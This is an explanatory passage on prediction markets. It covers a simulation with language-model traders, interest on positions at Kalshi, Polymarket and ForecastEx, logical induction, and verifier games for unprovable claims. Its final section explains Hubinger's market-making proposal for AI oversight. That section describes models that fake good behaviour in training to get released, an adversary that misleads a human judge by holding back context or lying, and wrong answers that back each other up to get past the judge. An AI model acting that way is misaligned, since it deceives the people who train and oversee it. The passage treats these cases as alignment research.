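In real prices, the cost of waiting is hard to separate from the difficulty of forecasting distant events. The large exchanges also began paying interest on positions only recently, so few long markets have settled since. Maresca therefore ran 400 simulated markets in February 2026 for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026).

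Each market had ten traders, all copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. All ten had instructions to maximise their final wealth, five with a high tolerance for risk and five with a medium one. Each started with $10,000 and private evidence, the number of successes in 200 random draws made with the event's true probability. That probability was either 5 or 95 percent, which the traders did not know. They traded yes and no shares for ten rounds.

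Half of the markets were to pay out in four days and half in two years. After the last round, traders divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one. Over two years the safe one returned 8 percent and the risky one 20 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 23 percent. Over four days the returns were 0.044 and 0.11 percent, too small to matter.

In half of the markets at each horizon, traders also earned interest on their shares, at the same rate as the safe investment. Maresca tested only one way of paying it, a single payment based on the market value of the shares at the end of trading. The averages for the four groups of 100 markets were:

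| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Gap between the final price and traders' average belief (points) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end (percent) | 74.9 | 16.9 | 74.4 | 61.6 |
| Total trading (dollars) | 135,239 | 120,057 | 143,590 | 157,395 |
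| Gap between best buying and selling prices at the end (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 percentage points. Interest cut this increase by about 83 percent, to 0.12 points. The second row helps explain why the longer wait increased the error. The traders' beliefs were closer to the truth than the price was, but in the two-year markets they did less to bring the price into line with those beliefs.

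Maresca calls the 0.72 points a pricing bias, but the figure measures the size of the errors, not their direction. Antweiler's 2012 model of waiting costs, which Maresca extended to fit the experiment, predicts that a two-year wait should move prices about 6 points toward 50 percent. The average error of 2.8 points is still too small for prices to have shifted that much. Page and Clemen had earlier analyzed trades on the exchange Intrade and found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Maresca suggests that much of this may reflect real uncertainty about distant events.

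The effect on accuracy depends on which price is used. The table uses the last trade. With the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, the longer wait added only 0.40 points to the final error, and neither this increase nor the benefit of interest was statistically significant. The effect on participation is much clearer, and Maresca considers it the more important result. When traders commit more money, it should cost more to push the price away from their beliefs.

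### What a simulated delay leaves out

The two-year wait and the returns available elsewhere were hypothetical, described only in the traders' instructions. An advantage of this design is that traders in both groups had equally good evidence, so the longer wait could not have made the event harder to forecast. These traders committed less money when told it could earn more elsewhere, and paying interest on open positions reversed most of that drop.

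The experiment probably understates how much a real wait affects prices. The outside investments became available only after the last round, so a trader could buy shares in round one and sell them in round nine without giving up any interest. On a real exchange, holding shares costs a trader interest every month.

All the evidence also arrived before trading began. If traders can earn an 8 percent return elsewhere and the true probability is 95 percent, they have no incentive to correct a price between about 88 and 95 cents, by the same arithmetic as in the ten-year example. A price that starts near 95 cents can stay there. The experiment did not test whether a two-year market would recover after a large mistaken bet or unexpected news, when a shortage of willing traders should do the most damage.

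The simulated traders also could not run short of cash or lose faith in the exchange. Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely bought shares in pilot runs, so participation probably looks higher than it would if they had been included. He acknowledges that two years is short compared with the decades involved in climate questions.

### Interest on cash and on positions

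Paying interest only on cash doesn't help long-running markets, because a trader stops earning interest on the money she spends on shares. Interest on positions continues after the purchase, but it is usually based on the shares' current value, not what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, so she now earns interest on $250 instead of $500.

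In the ten-year example, suppose the exchange pays the same 5 percent as the bank on market value each year, and the price stays constant until the market settles. A buyer at 70 cents then earns as much interest as at the bank and also expects to gain 20 cents at settlement. Any price other than 90 cents gives somebody a reason to trade. If the exchange pays only 3.5 percent, traders have no reason to correct a wrong price between about 76 and 92 cents. Someone who would otherwise hold stocks that return 10 percent a year would pay no more than 44 cents for yes, even with the 3.5 percent interest.

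The cost to the exchange depends on what it does with the traders' money. It holds one dollar for each pair of yes and no shares, and the two shares together are worth about a dollar whatever their individual prices. Paying interest on their market value therefore costs about the same as paying interest on the dollar. If the exchange can invest that dollar at 4 percent and pays traders 3.5 percent, the return covers the interest and the exchange keeps the difference. If the dollar isn't invested, the money for the interest has to come from another source.

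### What the exchanges pay

Kalshi pays 3.50 percent annual interest on cash and open positions, valuing the positions each night at the last traded price. Interest accrues daily and is paid monthly. Only eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250 can earn it. When Kalshi launched the program in October 2024, the rate was 4.05 percent.

Polymarket pays 4.00 percent a year on positions in selected markets. It samples their value once an hour at the midpoint price and pays the reward daily. According to the terms it published in March 2026, the money comes from its own treasury, and it may limit the total. The terms list 13 eligible events, including the 2026 midterm elections and several national leaders' possible departures before 2027. The most distant is the 2028 presidential election.

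The brokerage Interactive Brokers offers contracts from ForecastEx, an affiliated exchange. According to Interactive Brokers' *Prediction Markets*, these contracts pay holders of both yes and no shares 3.13 percent a year on the shares' closing market value. Interactive Brokers has described the rate as half a percentage point below the midpoint of the US central bank's interest rate range. All three companies can change their rates at any time, so a buyer of a ten-year contract would not know how much interest it would earn.

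Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and that the time left until settlement affected prices less on Kalshi. They treat this as only suggestive, since the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and questions. They also describe how Polymarket's selective rewards could make prices less accurate in the markets that don't receive them. A trader can earn about 4 percent without betting on the outcome by holding equal numbers of yes and no shares in an eligible market, so she might demand a higher return before putting money into other markets. Gebele and Matthes do not yet see this effect clearly in the data.

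On questions with several possible winners, though not on a single yes/no question, an exchange can instead release some of the money early. If one of three candidates must win, someone who holds a "no" share on each of two candidates is certain to collect on at least one. In some such markets, Polymarket lets the holder swap the two shares for a dollar in cash and a "yes" share on the third. Gebele and Matthes found that the prices of near-certain outcomes were closer to a dollar in these markets, especially those with many outcomes.

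Another approach is to hold the stakes in an asset that traders would own anyway. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) proposes bitcoin. For people who would have held bitcoin, this removes the cost of waiting, but everyone else has to accept its price swings to bet on an election.

### What interest leaves unsolved

Interest at the bank's rate compensates traders for waiting, but not for the risk that the exchange fails. Suppose traders in the ten-year market receive the full 5 percent but think there is a 2 percent chance each year that the exchange will fail and take their money. Wrong prices between about 69 and 92 cents then go uncorrected again. Neyman also mentions that a government might freeze the exchange's funds.

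Even if the exchange survives, it may change how it decides outcomes. In its March 2026 terms, Polymarket announced a new system for rewards and for resolving markets, to which holders would have to migrate. Someone who buys a share in the 2028 election is therefore trusting rules that Polymarket may not have written yet. The wording of a question can also become unclear. The Iran contract was ambiguous within weeks, and over ten years an organisation named in a question may close or a country may change its borders. Traders have to price in how a future arbiter would interpret the old wording, and a higher interest rate doesn't make that easier.

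The ten-year example also assumes that buyers hold their shares to the end, which many don't intend to do. Neyman explains the bets on Christ's return by saying that the buyers expected to resell, an idea he got from a friend who trades on Polymarket. If something more exciting came up, people holding "no" shares would sell them to get cash to bet on it, which would raise the price of "yes". Neyman says this had happened around the 2024 US election. In late October, "yes" shares on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. On election day they reached about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her wanted their money for other bets. Interest at the bank's rate would hardly have stopped them, since they were hoping to earn far more within a day.

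A side bet can move a price as well. In February 2026, Polymarket users could bet on whether the price of a similar contract, on Christ's return before 2027, would be above 5 cents at a set time. According to InGame, that price rose from around 2.5 cents to 4.7 after the side market opened. The lawyer Ted Frank, cited by Gizmodo, said bettors were pushing the price up to win the side bet. They failed, and the side market settled at zero after drawing more than $665,000 in trades.

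Reselling can also make prices more accurate. A trader who buys yes at 70 cents and expects others to bid it up to 90 within a month can ignore the ten-year wait. But she depends on later buyers, who face the same wait unless they also expect to resell. She is then forecasting what other traders will pay. The designs in a later section are similar, since they pay people according to later forecasts. If a statement is never decided, interest can't make up for the wait, because holders never receive a final payout.

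## Logical induction: mathematical claims settled by proof or never

The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. A market on the conjecture could pay out when somebody finds a proof or refutation, but there may be none to find. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list, and that covers ordinary arithmetic, leaves some statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. A market on such a statement would never pay holders of either yes or no shares.

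In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) designed a theoretical market that prices mathematical claims even if they may never be settled. The traders are computer programs, and an algorithm sets the prices. The researchers wanted to know what probabilities a reasoner with limited time should give to such claims. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as the premises it follows from. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit would more sensibly say 10 percent.

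### Proofs that arrive day by day

This market's resolution source is a *deductive process*, a procedure that lists proved statements over time. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem provable from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms of arithmetic, in at most n characters.

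Each day, the market has a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in the language. A trader is a program that produces a list of purchases and sales for each day. The list may depend on prices up to and including that day's. The market fills every order at the day's prices, and traders may sell shares they don't own.

Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the traders in two ways. The time a trader takes to compute its strategy for day n may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, which is the usual standard for "efficient" in computer science. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. The second condition deals with sentences about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would trade at every price, so no price could balance the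 market. If its orders must change smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

### Valuing shares before the answer is known

To judge whether a trader is winning, the market has to value shares in undecided sentences, which it does in every "world" that the proofs so far leave open. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is consistent with Dₙ if it labels every sentence in Dₙ true and follows the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that a sentence and its negation never have the same label. Such a world may still label false arithmetical claims true if the deductive process has not yet ruled them out.

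In an example from the paper, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. (The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.) The trader pays $2.47 overall. A share it holds is worth a dollar in worlds where the sentence is true, and a share it has sold costs it a dollar there, so its position is worth:

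| 1 + 1 = 2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | +$0.53 |
| true | false | +$1.53 |
| false | true | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$5.47 |

Once the deductive process lists 1 + 1 = 2, the last two rows drop out. The trader is then ahead whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

The definition extends this calculation to all days. Let Tᵢ be the trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash it paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of everything it has accumulated by day n according to world W. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

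{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is any world consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, put it more loosely: no efficient strategy with a finite tolerance for risk can earn unbounded profits.

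Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader's worst valuation is a loss of $49.50 on day 99. From day 100, its shares are worth a dollar each in every remaining world, and it gains another 50 cents a day. Because the trader can gain without limit while risking only a bounded loss, this market is not a logical inductor.

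The definition requires a trader's losses to be bounded in every world that proofs have not yet excluded, so the trader must account for even an unlikely disaster until a proof rules it out. The gains need to be unbounded only in some of those worlds, and they count even if no proof ever confirms those worlds and the trader never collects.

### Prices for statements that never pay

This way of valuing shares gives undecidable statements a price. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once the process lists "A or B", at least one of them is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. The trader has gained at least 5 dollars, although neither sentence has been proved. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the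 purchase forever.

The same applies to a sentence and its negation, since exactly one of them is true in every world. If the two prices add up to 90 cents, buying both guarantees a profit of 10 cents. The prices must therefore eventually add up to a dollar, much as yes and no prices do on Polymarket. A market that paid only after a proof was found would have no such constraint, and an undecidable sentence and its negation would both be worth nothing.

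The price of an undecidable sentence also cannot fall to zero. Consider a trader with one dollar that spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25, and so on. It can never lose more than its dollar. If the price kept falling toward zero, the trader would accumulate more and more shares. Because the process never refutes the sentence, there would always be a world in which each share was worth a dollar, so the trader would be exploiting the market. The same reasoning applied to the negation shows that the price cannot rise to a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the price stays a minimum distance from both ends, and that this distance is larger for sentences that a short program can write out.

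Traders never collect the profits that support these prices. In the long run, the price of an undecidable sentence can be read as the weighted share of consistent completions of the axioms in which the sentence is true. The guarantees do not determine a single weighting, and no payout ever tests it. Many mathematicians would say that an undecidable statement about whole numbers is still either true or false, but the market has no way to reward a trader for knowing which.

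### How an algorithm finds such prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm adds one trader a day from a list of all efficient traders and limits each trader's losses to a set budget. It then combines their orders, giving the kth trader's orders a weight of 1/2^(k+b) when its budget is b dollars. For example, the third trader's orders have a weight of 1/32 when its budget is 2 dollars. With these weights, the traders' combined losses never exceed 2 dollars.

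Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined orders could gain at most a tiny amount in any world, and this limit shrinks daily. Such prices can always be found because the orders change continuously with the prices. If any one trader could exploit the market, its share of the combined gains would eventually outgrow the 2 dollars that the others can lose, so the combination would exploit the market too. The chosen prices prevent this, so no trader can exploit the market.

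### What the definition guarantees

Several useful properties follow, and most are proved by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence must eventually converge. If it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying one share at 40 and selling it at 60. The trader has to keep its position small, because one that bought ten shares, then 100, then 1,000 would risk ever larger losses and would not count as exploiting the market.

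The settled prices also obey the laws of probability. Theorems go to a dollar and refutable sentences to zero, and if one sentence implies another, the second ends up priced at least as high as the first. A slow procedure could achieve some of this by waiting for proofs, so the more surprising guarantee is the one about sentences the deductive process has not yet reached.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Let the nth sentence be the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. Running the program on input n proves the nth sentence, but the runs take longer and longer as n grows, and the 50th might take a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth sentence on day n must still approach a dollar as n grows, however far the proofs fall behind. Otherwise, a trader could buy whenever the price was below, say,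 95 cents, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

When the answers show no pattern that an efficient trader can detect, prices approach the long-run frequency. For example, a sentence of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7", for very large n, will trade near 10 cents until the process can compute the digit. If exactly one of several sentences must be true, their prices will come to add up to a dollar even while nobody can tell which one is true.

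This requires traders who, unlike the buyers in the ten-year example, value a later gain as much as an earlier one. In a logical inductor, a gain of 5 cents counts in full even if it arrives after a million days, because the definition depends only on whether gains are bounded over all time.

### Slow, expensive and only as good as the axioms

So none of these guarantees covers any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the market would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. They also prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem, a day after which its price will stay above 99 cents or any other such level. A program could use such a function to decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. Someone who sees a price of 30 cents therefore cannot tell whether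 the market has had enough time.

The amount of computation required is an equally serious problem. The algorithm has to simulate a growing number of traders and find prices that balance all their orders by trying one combination of fractions after another. It makes no attempt to choose which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

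Even with unlimited time, prices follow the axioms, and the axioms may be wrong. If they contradict each other, the process eventually lists a contradiction, and no world is left in which shares have a value. No trader can exploit the market after that, so any prices satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues assume consistency to avoid this case. But consistent axioms can also prove falsehoods. If the Peano axioms are consistent, they remain so after someone adds the false axiom "the Peano axioms are inconsistent". A market built on the enlarged set would eventually price that axiom at a dollar, and a trader who knew it was false would lose money by selling it.

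Even with sound axioms, the prices of some true claims never reach a dollar. In the example of the program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2, the price of the claim about each separate input reaches a dollar. The claim about *all* inputs is also true, but the axioms cannot prove it, so its price settles below a dollar. Better engineering could not fix this, because no computable method can both make its probabilities consistent in the long run and become certain of every general claim whose instances all hold.

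### Being true and being proved

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object to letting a formal theory determine payouts. A contract that pays $1 when someone proves a claim is a bet on whether the claim *will be proved*. Suppose mathematicians are 95 percent sure that there are infinitely many twin primes but see only a 30 percent chance that anyone will ever prove it. The contract is then worth at most 30 cents, and a contract on a refutation is worth at most 5 cents.

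Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that logical induction avoids the simplest version of this problem, because it values shares in all consistent worlds. But a trader in that market still has to take the axioms for granted. They would like a market to provide a reason to trust a set of axioms, ideally "because formal theories make a lot of money on the market". They also note that logical induction makes little use of the connection between a general claim and its instances, and that it is hard to extend to questions outside formal logic.

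Their alternative starts from facts that everyone can check at a known time, such as whether 1,019 is prime or whether it rained in Oslo yesterday. It then extends to two kinds of open-ended claim. "An asteroid will strike the earth" is *verifiable* because, if it is true, everyone will eventually be able to see that it is. A share can pay a dollar when that happens. "An asteroid will never strike the earth" is *falsifiable* because it could be shown to be false but never to be true. For claims like this, the buyer receives the dollar immediately and must return it if the claim turns out to be false.

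The second contract works in theory, but a real exchange would have to get the dollar back from the buyer, perhaps thousands of years later. A strike at some point in the next few billion years is very likely, so the price should be low. But a buyer who expects to die before a strike might still pay 99 cents, because she does not expect to return the dollar.

The twin prime conjecture is neither verifiable nor falsifiable in this sense. It says that for every number, there is a larger pair of twin primes. A search can't confirm this, because any pair it finds could be the last, or refute it, because the next pair could lie beyond the numbers searched.

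Settling a mathematical claim by checking it up to higher and higher limits can give the wrong answer every time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with the claim "some number is at least as large as every number", which is false. But among the numbers up to 100 it is true, since 100 is at least as large as all of them, and it is also true up to 1,000 or a million. A contract whose price followed these checks would stay at a dollar forever.

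They also prove that no other formula can fix this in general. Claims can alternate between "for every" and "there is" any number of times. Once a market covers all claims with four such alternating layers, no computable rule can make payments that always approach a dollar for the true ones and zero for the false ones. No computable rule can always approach the logarithmic score either. This holds even if the arbiters are careful and honest, because no program could reliably settle all these claims, however much time it had.

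### The game for twin primes

When no proof settles a claim, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a game adapted from one by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. One player, the verifier, wins a dollar if the game ends in a true statement, and the other, the falsifier, wins it if the statement is false. The falsifier picks an example whenever the claim begins with "for every", and the verifier picks one whenever it begins with "there is". After a few moves, the players reach a statement that can be checked.

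For twin primes, the falsifier moves first and names a number, say 1,000. The verifier must answer with a larger pair and might choose 1,019 and 1,021. Both are prime, so the verifier collects the dollar. If the falsifier had named a million, 1,000,037 and 1,000,039 would have won. (In the full version, players may name several numbers at once, so a verifier who has narrowed the answer down to two candidates can offer both.)

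The price of the claim is what traders will pay to play the verifier's side. The contract can also be described as a pair of options. Someone who holds a "there is" claim may exchange it for any instance she chooses, or for a finite list of instances of which at least one must be true. Someone who holds a "for every" claim must accept an exchange for instances the opponent chooses, all of which must be true. A share in the twin prime conjecture thus becomes a share in "there is a pair above 1,000", and then a share in "1,019 and 1,021 are both prime".

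As in logical induction, the traders in the theoretical version are efficient programs, each with a limited amount of money, and every possible program eventually joins. The market matches buyers of a claim with buyers of its negation and has them play each other. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no program can make unlimited money from the resulting prices and that every price settles. The price of a claim goes to a dollar if the verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and to zero if the falsifier has one.

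### Truth, or the ability to find examples

The result is close to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires showing how to find it. A conventional mathematician may instead show that its absence would lead to a contradiction. In the game, a player earns nothing from such an argument unless it helps them choose a move.

In the long run, the price of the twin prime conjecture goes to a dollar if the conjecture is true and to zero if it is false, even if no proof exists. If it is true, a verifier can win by checking one number after another until a pair turns up. If it is false, there is a last pair, and a falsifier wins by naming any number beyond it. Nobody would know in advance which number to name, but some program among all possible programs names such a number, and that program will make money.

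The two can differ on claims with one more layer. One example is the claim that every computer program has a time limit such that, if it is still running at that point, it will run for ever. This is true, and the proof takes two lines. If the program stops at some point, that moment can serve as the limit, and if it never stops, any limit will do. In the game, the falsifier names a program, the verifier names a limit, and the falsifier wins by pointing to a later moment at which the program stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can compute a correct limit for every program, so no verifier can be sure to win. The falsifier cannot be sure to win either, because an opponent may happen to know the limit for the chosen program. The theorem guarantees only that the claim's price will settle somewhere, whereas a logical inductor based on the Peano axioms would price it at a dollar,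 because there is a proof.

With real players, even a contract on the twin prime conjecture would have a gap between its price and traders' confidence that the conjecture is true. A falsifier can write a number with a quadrillion digits in one line, as a power of ten, and no existing computer could find a pair of twin primes beyond it. If the game has a deadline, the verifier loses even though the conjecture may well be true. Traders who are 99 percent sure of the conjecture but see only a 20 percent chance of finding a pair in time would pay 20 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the verifier wins. Without a deadline, as in the theoretical version, the verifier can keep searching, but the dollar may not arrive for centuries, and the wait again lowers what traders will pay.

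Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recognise that moves may cost more to find on one side than on the other. They suggest a separate market for strategies, so that the cost of a strategy can be added back to the price. If the verifier's side trades at 70 cents and a good strategy costs 25 cents, the estimate for the claim would be 95 percent. This works only where somebody can supply the strategy, so in practice the game rewards players for backing a true claim only to the extent that they can find the examples that demonstrate it.

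### Which questions about the world fit

The game works for any claim that breaks down into observable facts, including claims outside mathematics. "Every species will eventually die out" has the same form as the twin prime conjecture. The falsifier names a species, and the verifier names a date by which it will be gone. Many statistical claims have three layers. For example, "60 percent of patients respond to this drug in the long run" means that for every margin of error, there is a number of patients after which the observed share always stays within that margin. The verifier in these games has to predict what will happen because she cannot compute the answer as a mathematician could. She also has a reason to name a very distant date or a very large number of patients, which again postpones the payout.

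Other questions may never be settled by an observable fact. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example "Bob committed the crime", which is either true or false even if no future observation reveals which. The claim is still useful because it is related to others that people can check, such as whether investigators will find evidence or whether office supplies will go missing if someone hires Bob. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine a market that would itself determine which hidden facts of this kind to include and how to settle bets on them, but leave it as an ambitious research problem.

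Questions of value are even harder to settle. Two people could agree on all of a plan's effects and still disagree about whether it was a mistake, and no further fact would settle the disagreement. A market can replace the question with one about people's opinions. For example, a design called AI safety via market making uses a human judge's final opinion where logical induction uses a proof.

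## AI safety via market making: predicting a human judge's final opinion

When a question may never be settled by proof, a market can resolve to a person's opinion instead. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training AI models with a human judge's final opinion as the resolution source. It aims to get honest answers from AI systems that know more than the people questioning them. A system rewarded for answers people find convincing may learn to convince them whether or not it is right. Hubinger proposes that one model predict what the judge will think after hearing the arguments, while another looks for arguments that would change that prediction.

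The proposal grew out of debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner.

### One model predicts and the other argues

Hubinger calls the two models M and Adv, here the predictor and the adversary. For a yes/no question, a training round goes as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability that the judge will give to yes at the end.
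2. The adversary, which can also put other questions to the predictor, writes the argument that it expects to change this prediction most.
3. The predictor reads the new argument and predicts again.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing or they reach a set limit.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Let pₜ be the prediction at step t and p* the judge's final probability. The predictor's reward for that step is

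p* × ln(pₜ) + (1 − p*) × ln(1 − pₜ),

and the adversary's is |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the distance its argument moved the prediction. The predictor's reward is the logarithmic scoring rule with the judge's probability in place of a yes or a no, so a predictor that is unsure what the judge will say does best by reporting the average p* it expects.

Suppose the question is whether a town should build a flood barrier. The predictor first predicts that the judge will answer 60 percent. The adversary argues that moving the 40 houses at risk would be cheaper, and the prediction falls to 30. The adversary then points out that this cost estimate leaves out the hospital, which also floods, and the prediction rises to 70. A third argument, about construction noise, doesn't change the prediction. The judge reads all three arguments and answers 70 percent.

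| Prediction | Next argument | Predictor's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Moving the houses is cheaper | −0.63 | 0.30 |
| 30% | The estimate omits the hospital | −0.95 | 0.40 |
| 70% | Construction will be noisy | −0.61 | 0 |

The predictor's worst prediction was 30 percent, which relied on an argument that the next one undermined. Training should teach it to discount such arguments and eventually to predict 70 percent before it receives any arguments. The adversary could then earn no reward. The developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor, which is supposed to give the judge's considered opinion without the discussion.

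Hubinger extends the method to open-ended questions by having the predictor assign a probability to every answer the judge might write. The adversary's reward then measures how far its argument shifts the whole set of probabilities.

### Traders who can change the outcome

The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. Suppose a yes share costs 60 cents, and a trader with $100 knows an argument that would lower the judge's probability of yes to 30 percent. She buys 250 shares of no at 40 cents each and makes the argument. Each share is now worth 70 cents on average, so her $100 has become $175. If the price holds steady even though traders could profit this way, presumably no argument they know would move the judge much. The price is then an estimate of what the judge would think after hearing every available argument, including those nobody has made.

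Polymarket traders also argue with UMA's token holders before a vote. Influence from people with money at stake is a weakness there, but Hubinger's design depends on it. If a trader misleads the judge, the next trader can profit by correcting the mistake, provided that the judge can recognise the correction.

### What Hubinger hoped to gain over debate

A debate gives the judge the best arguments for two positions. If a railway could take five routes, two debaters might cover only two of them, while Hubinger's adversary could argue for any route at any step. Hubinger therefore expects the predictor to come closer than debate to the judge's "reflective equilibrium", the opinion that remains after considering all the relevant arguments.

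Hubinger also wanted models that can be trained one step at a time. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a possibly dishonest expert whenever the expert changes the listener's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would fail because an expert who plans ahead would split the evidence into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger's adversary could gain reward the same way, so he requires both models to be myopic, optimizing only the reward for the current step.

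Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage. One fear about advanced AI is that a model might behave well in training only so that its developers will release it, which requires planning ahead. Debaters have to plan to the end of a debate, so an inspector would need to establish how far ahead they plan. In market making, any planning across steps would be a warning sign, and Hubinger expects that to be easier to detect. He proposes penalising the predictor when a human judges that it is probably planning ahead, although the human would rely partly on the predictor's help to make that judgement.

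A myopic adversary can still mislead the judge for a while. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a persuasive claim raises the probability of an event from 10 to 40 percent, but the claim and its context together raise it only to 20. Under Hubinger's reward, an adversary that reveals both earns 0.10, while one that reveals only the claim earns 0.30 and can earn another 0.20 by adding the context at the next step. If the process stops before that step, the judge never hears the context.

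Hubinger would discourage outright lies by letting each new adversary question a saved copy of the previous one and inspect its internal workings. If a lie raises the prediction from 60 to 90 percent, exposing it should bring the prediction back to 60 and earn the new adversary a reward of 0.30. The adversary that lied keeps its own 0.30, because a myopic reward does not depend on what happens later. Lying stops earning a reward only once the predictor learns to account for the later exposure and no longer changes its prediction in response to the lie.

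### How much of an argument the judge must check

In the comments on Hubinger's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that, for the same amount of reading, market making can handle fewer problems than debate. He compared the two methods with two classes of problem from computer science.

NP contains the problems where a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. A large sudoku may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so it may be too long to write down. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, and computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE contains harder ones.

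Shah argues that a market-making judge must reach the right conclusion from the arguments they are given, as with a sudoku solution. In a debate, the judge only has to decide which side is right about one disputed step. The debaters can choose that step from an enormous tree of possible arguments, most of which the judge never sees.

He used the example of adding N numbers, say 1,024, when each argument may combine only two. In a debate, one side claims a total and a sum for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, either one of the half sums is wrong or the two don't add up to the total. The other side picks the faulty half, and the debaters divide it again. After ten divisions they reach a single number that the judge can look up. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe the adversary's claim about half a list, so the adversary would have to show all 1,023 additions.

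Hubinger answered that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers instead. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the adversary may point to that number. For a longer list, it may cite the predictor's totals for the two halves, x and y, and conclude that the full total is x + y.

Suppose the question is the total of the list 3, 5, 2, 7. If the predictor predicted 4 for the list containing only 3, the adversary could point to the 3 and earn a reward. A predictor that leaves the adversary nothing to gain must therefore get single numbers right. It must also get pairs right, giving 8 for 3 and 5, and 9 for 2 and 7, because the adversary could otherwise use the single numbers to correct it. If it predicted 16 for the whole list, the adversary could add 8 and 9 and move the judge to 17. The same reasoning extends to a list of any length. A fully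 trained predictor gives the correct total immediately, and the judge never has to check more than one addition.

Hubinger's later post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists debate at PSPACE and market making at EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. EXP includes all of PSPACE. The post lists debate with cross-examination higher, at NEXP, which includes all of EXP.

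These results assume perfectly trained models and a judge who follows the prescribed strategy. Shah accepted that market making could in principle solve any problem a computer can, if the judge trusts the predictor's answers and training doesn't break down. He doubted either condition would hold. Another commenter pointed out that small errors build up. If the predictor gets each addition right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all 1,023 are right is about 36 percent.

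### Wrong answers that support each other

Shah objected to letting the adversary cite the predictor because two wrong answers can support each other. Suppose the predictor gives the answers 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. The adversary can defend each answer by citing the other. Anyone can see the mistake with numbers this small, but Shah asks the reader to imagine equations so long that the judge can check only that each follows from the other, not whether either is correct. The judge would accept both arguments, so the predictor would have no incentive to change its answers.

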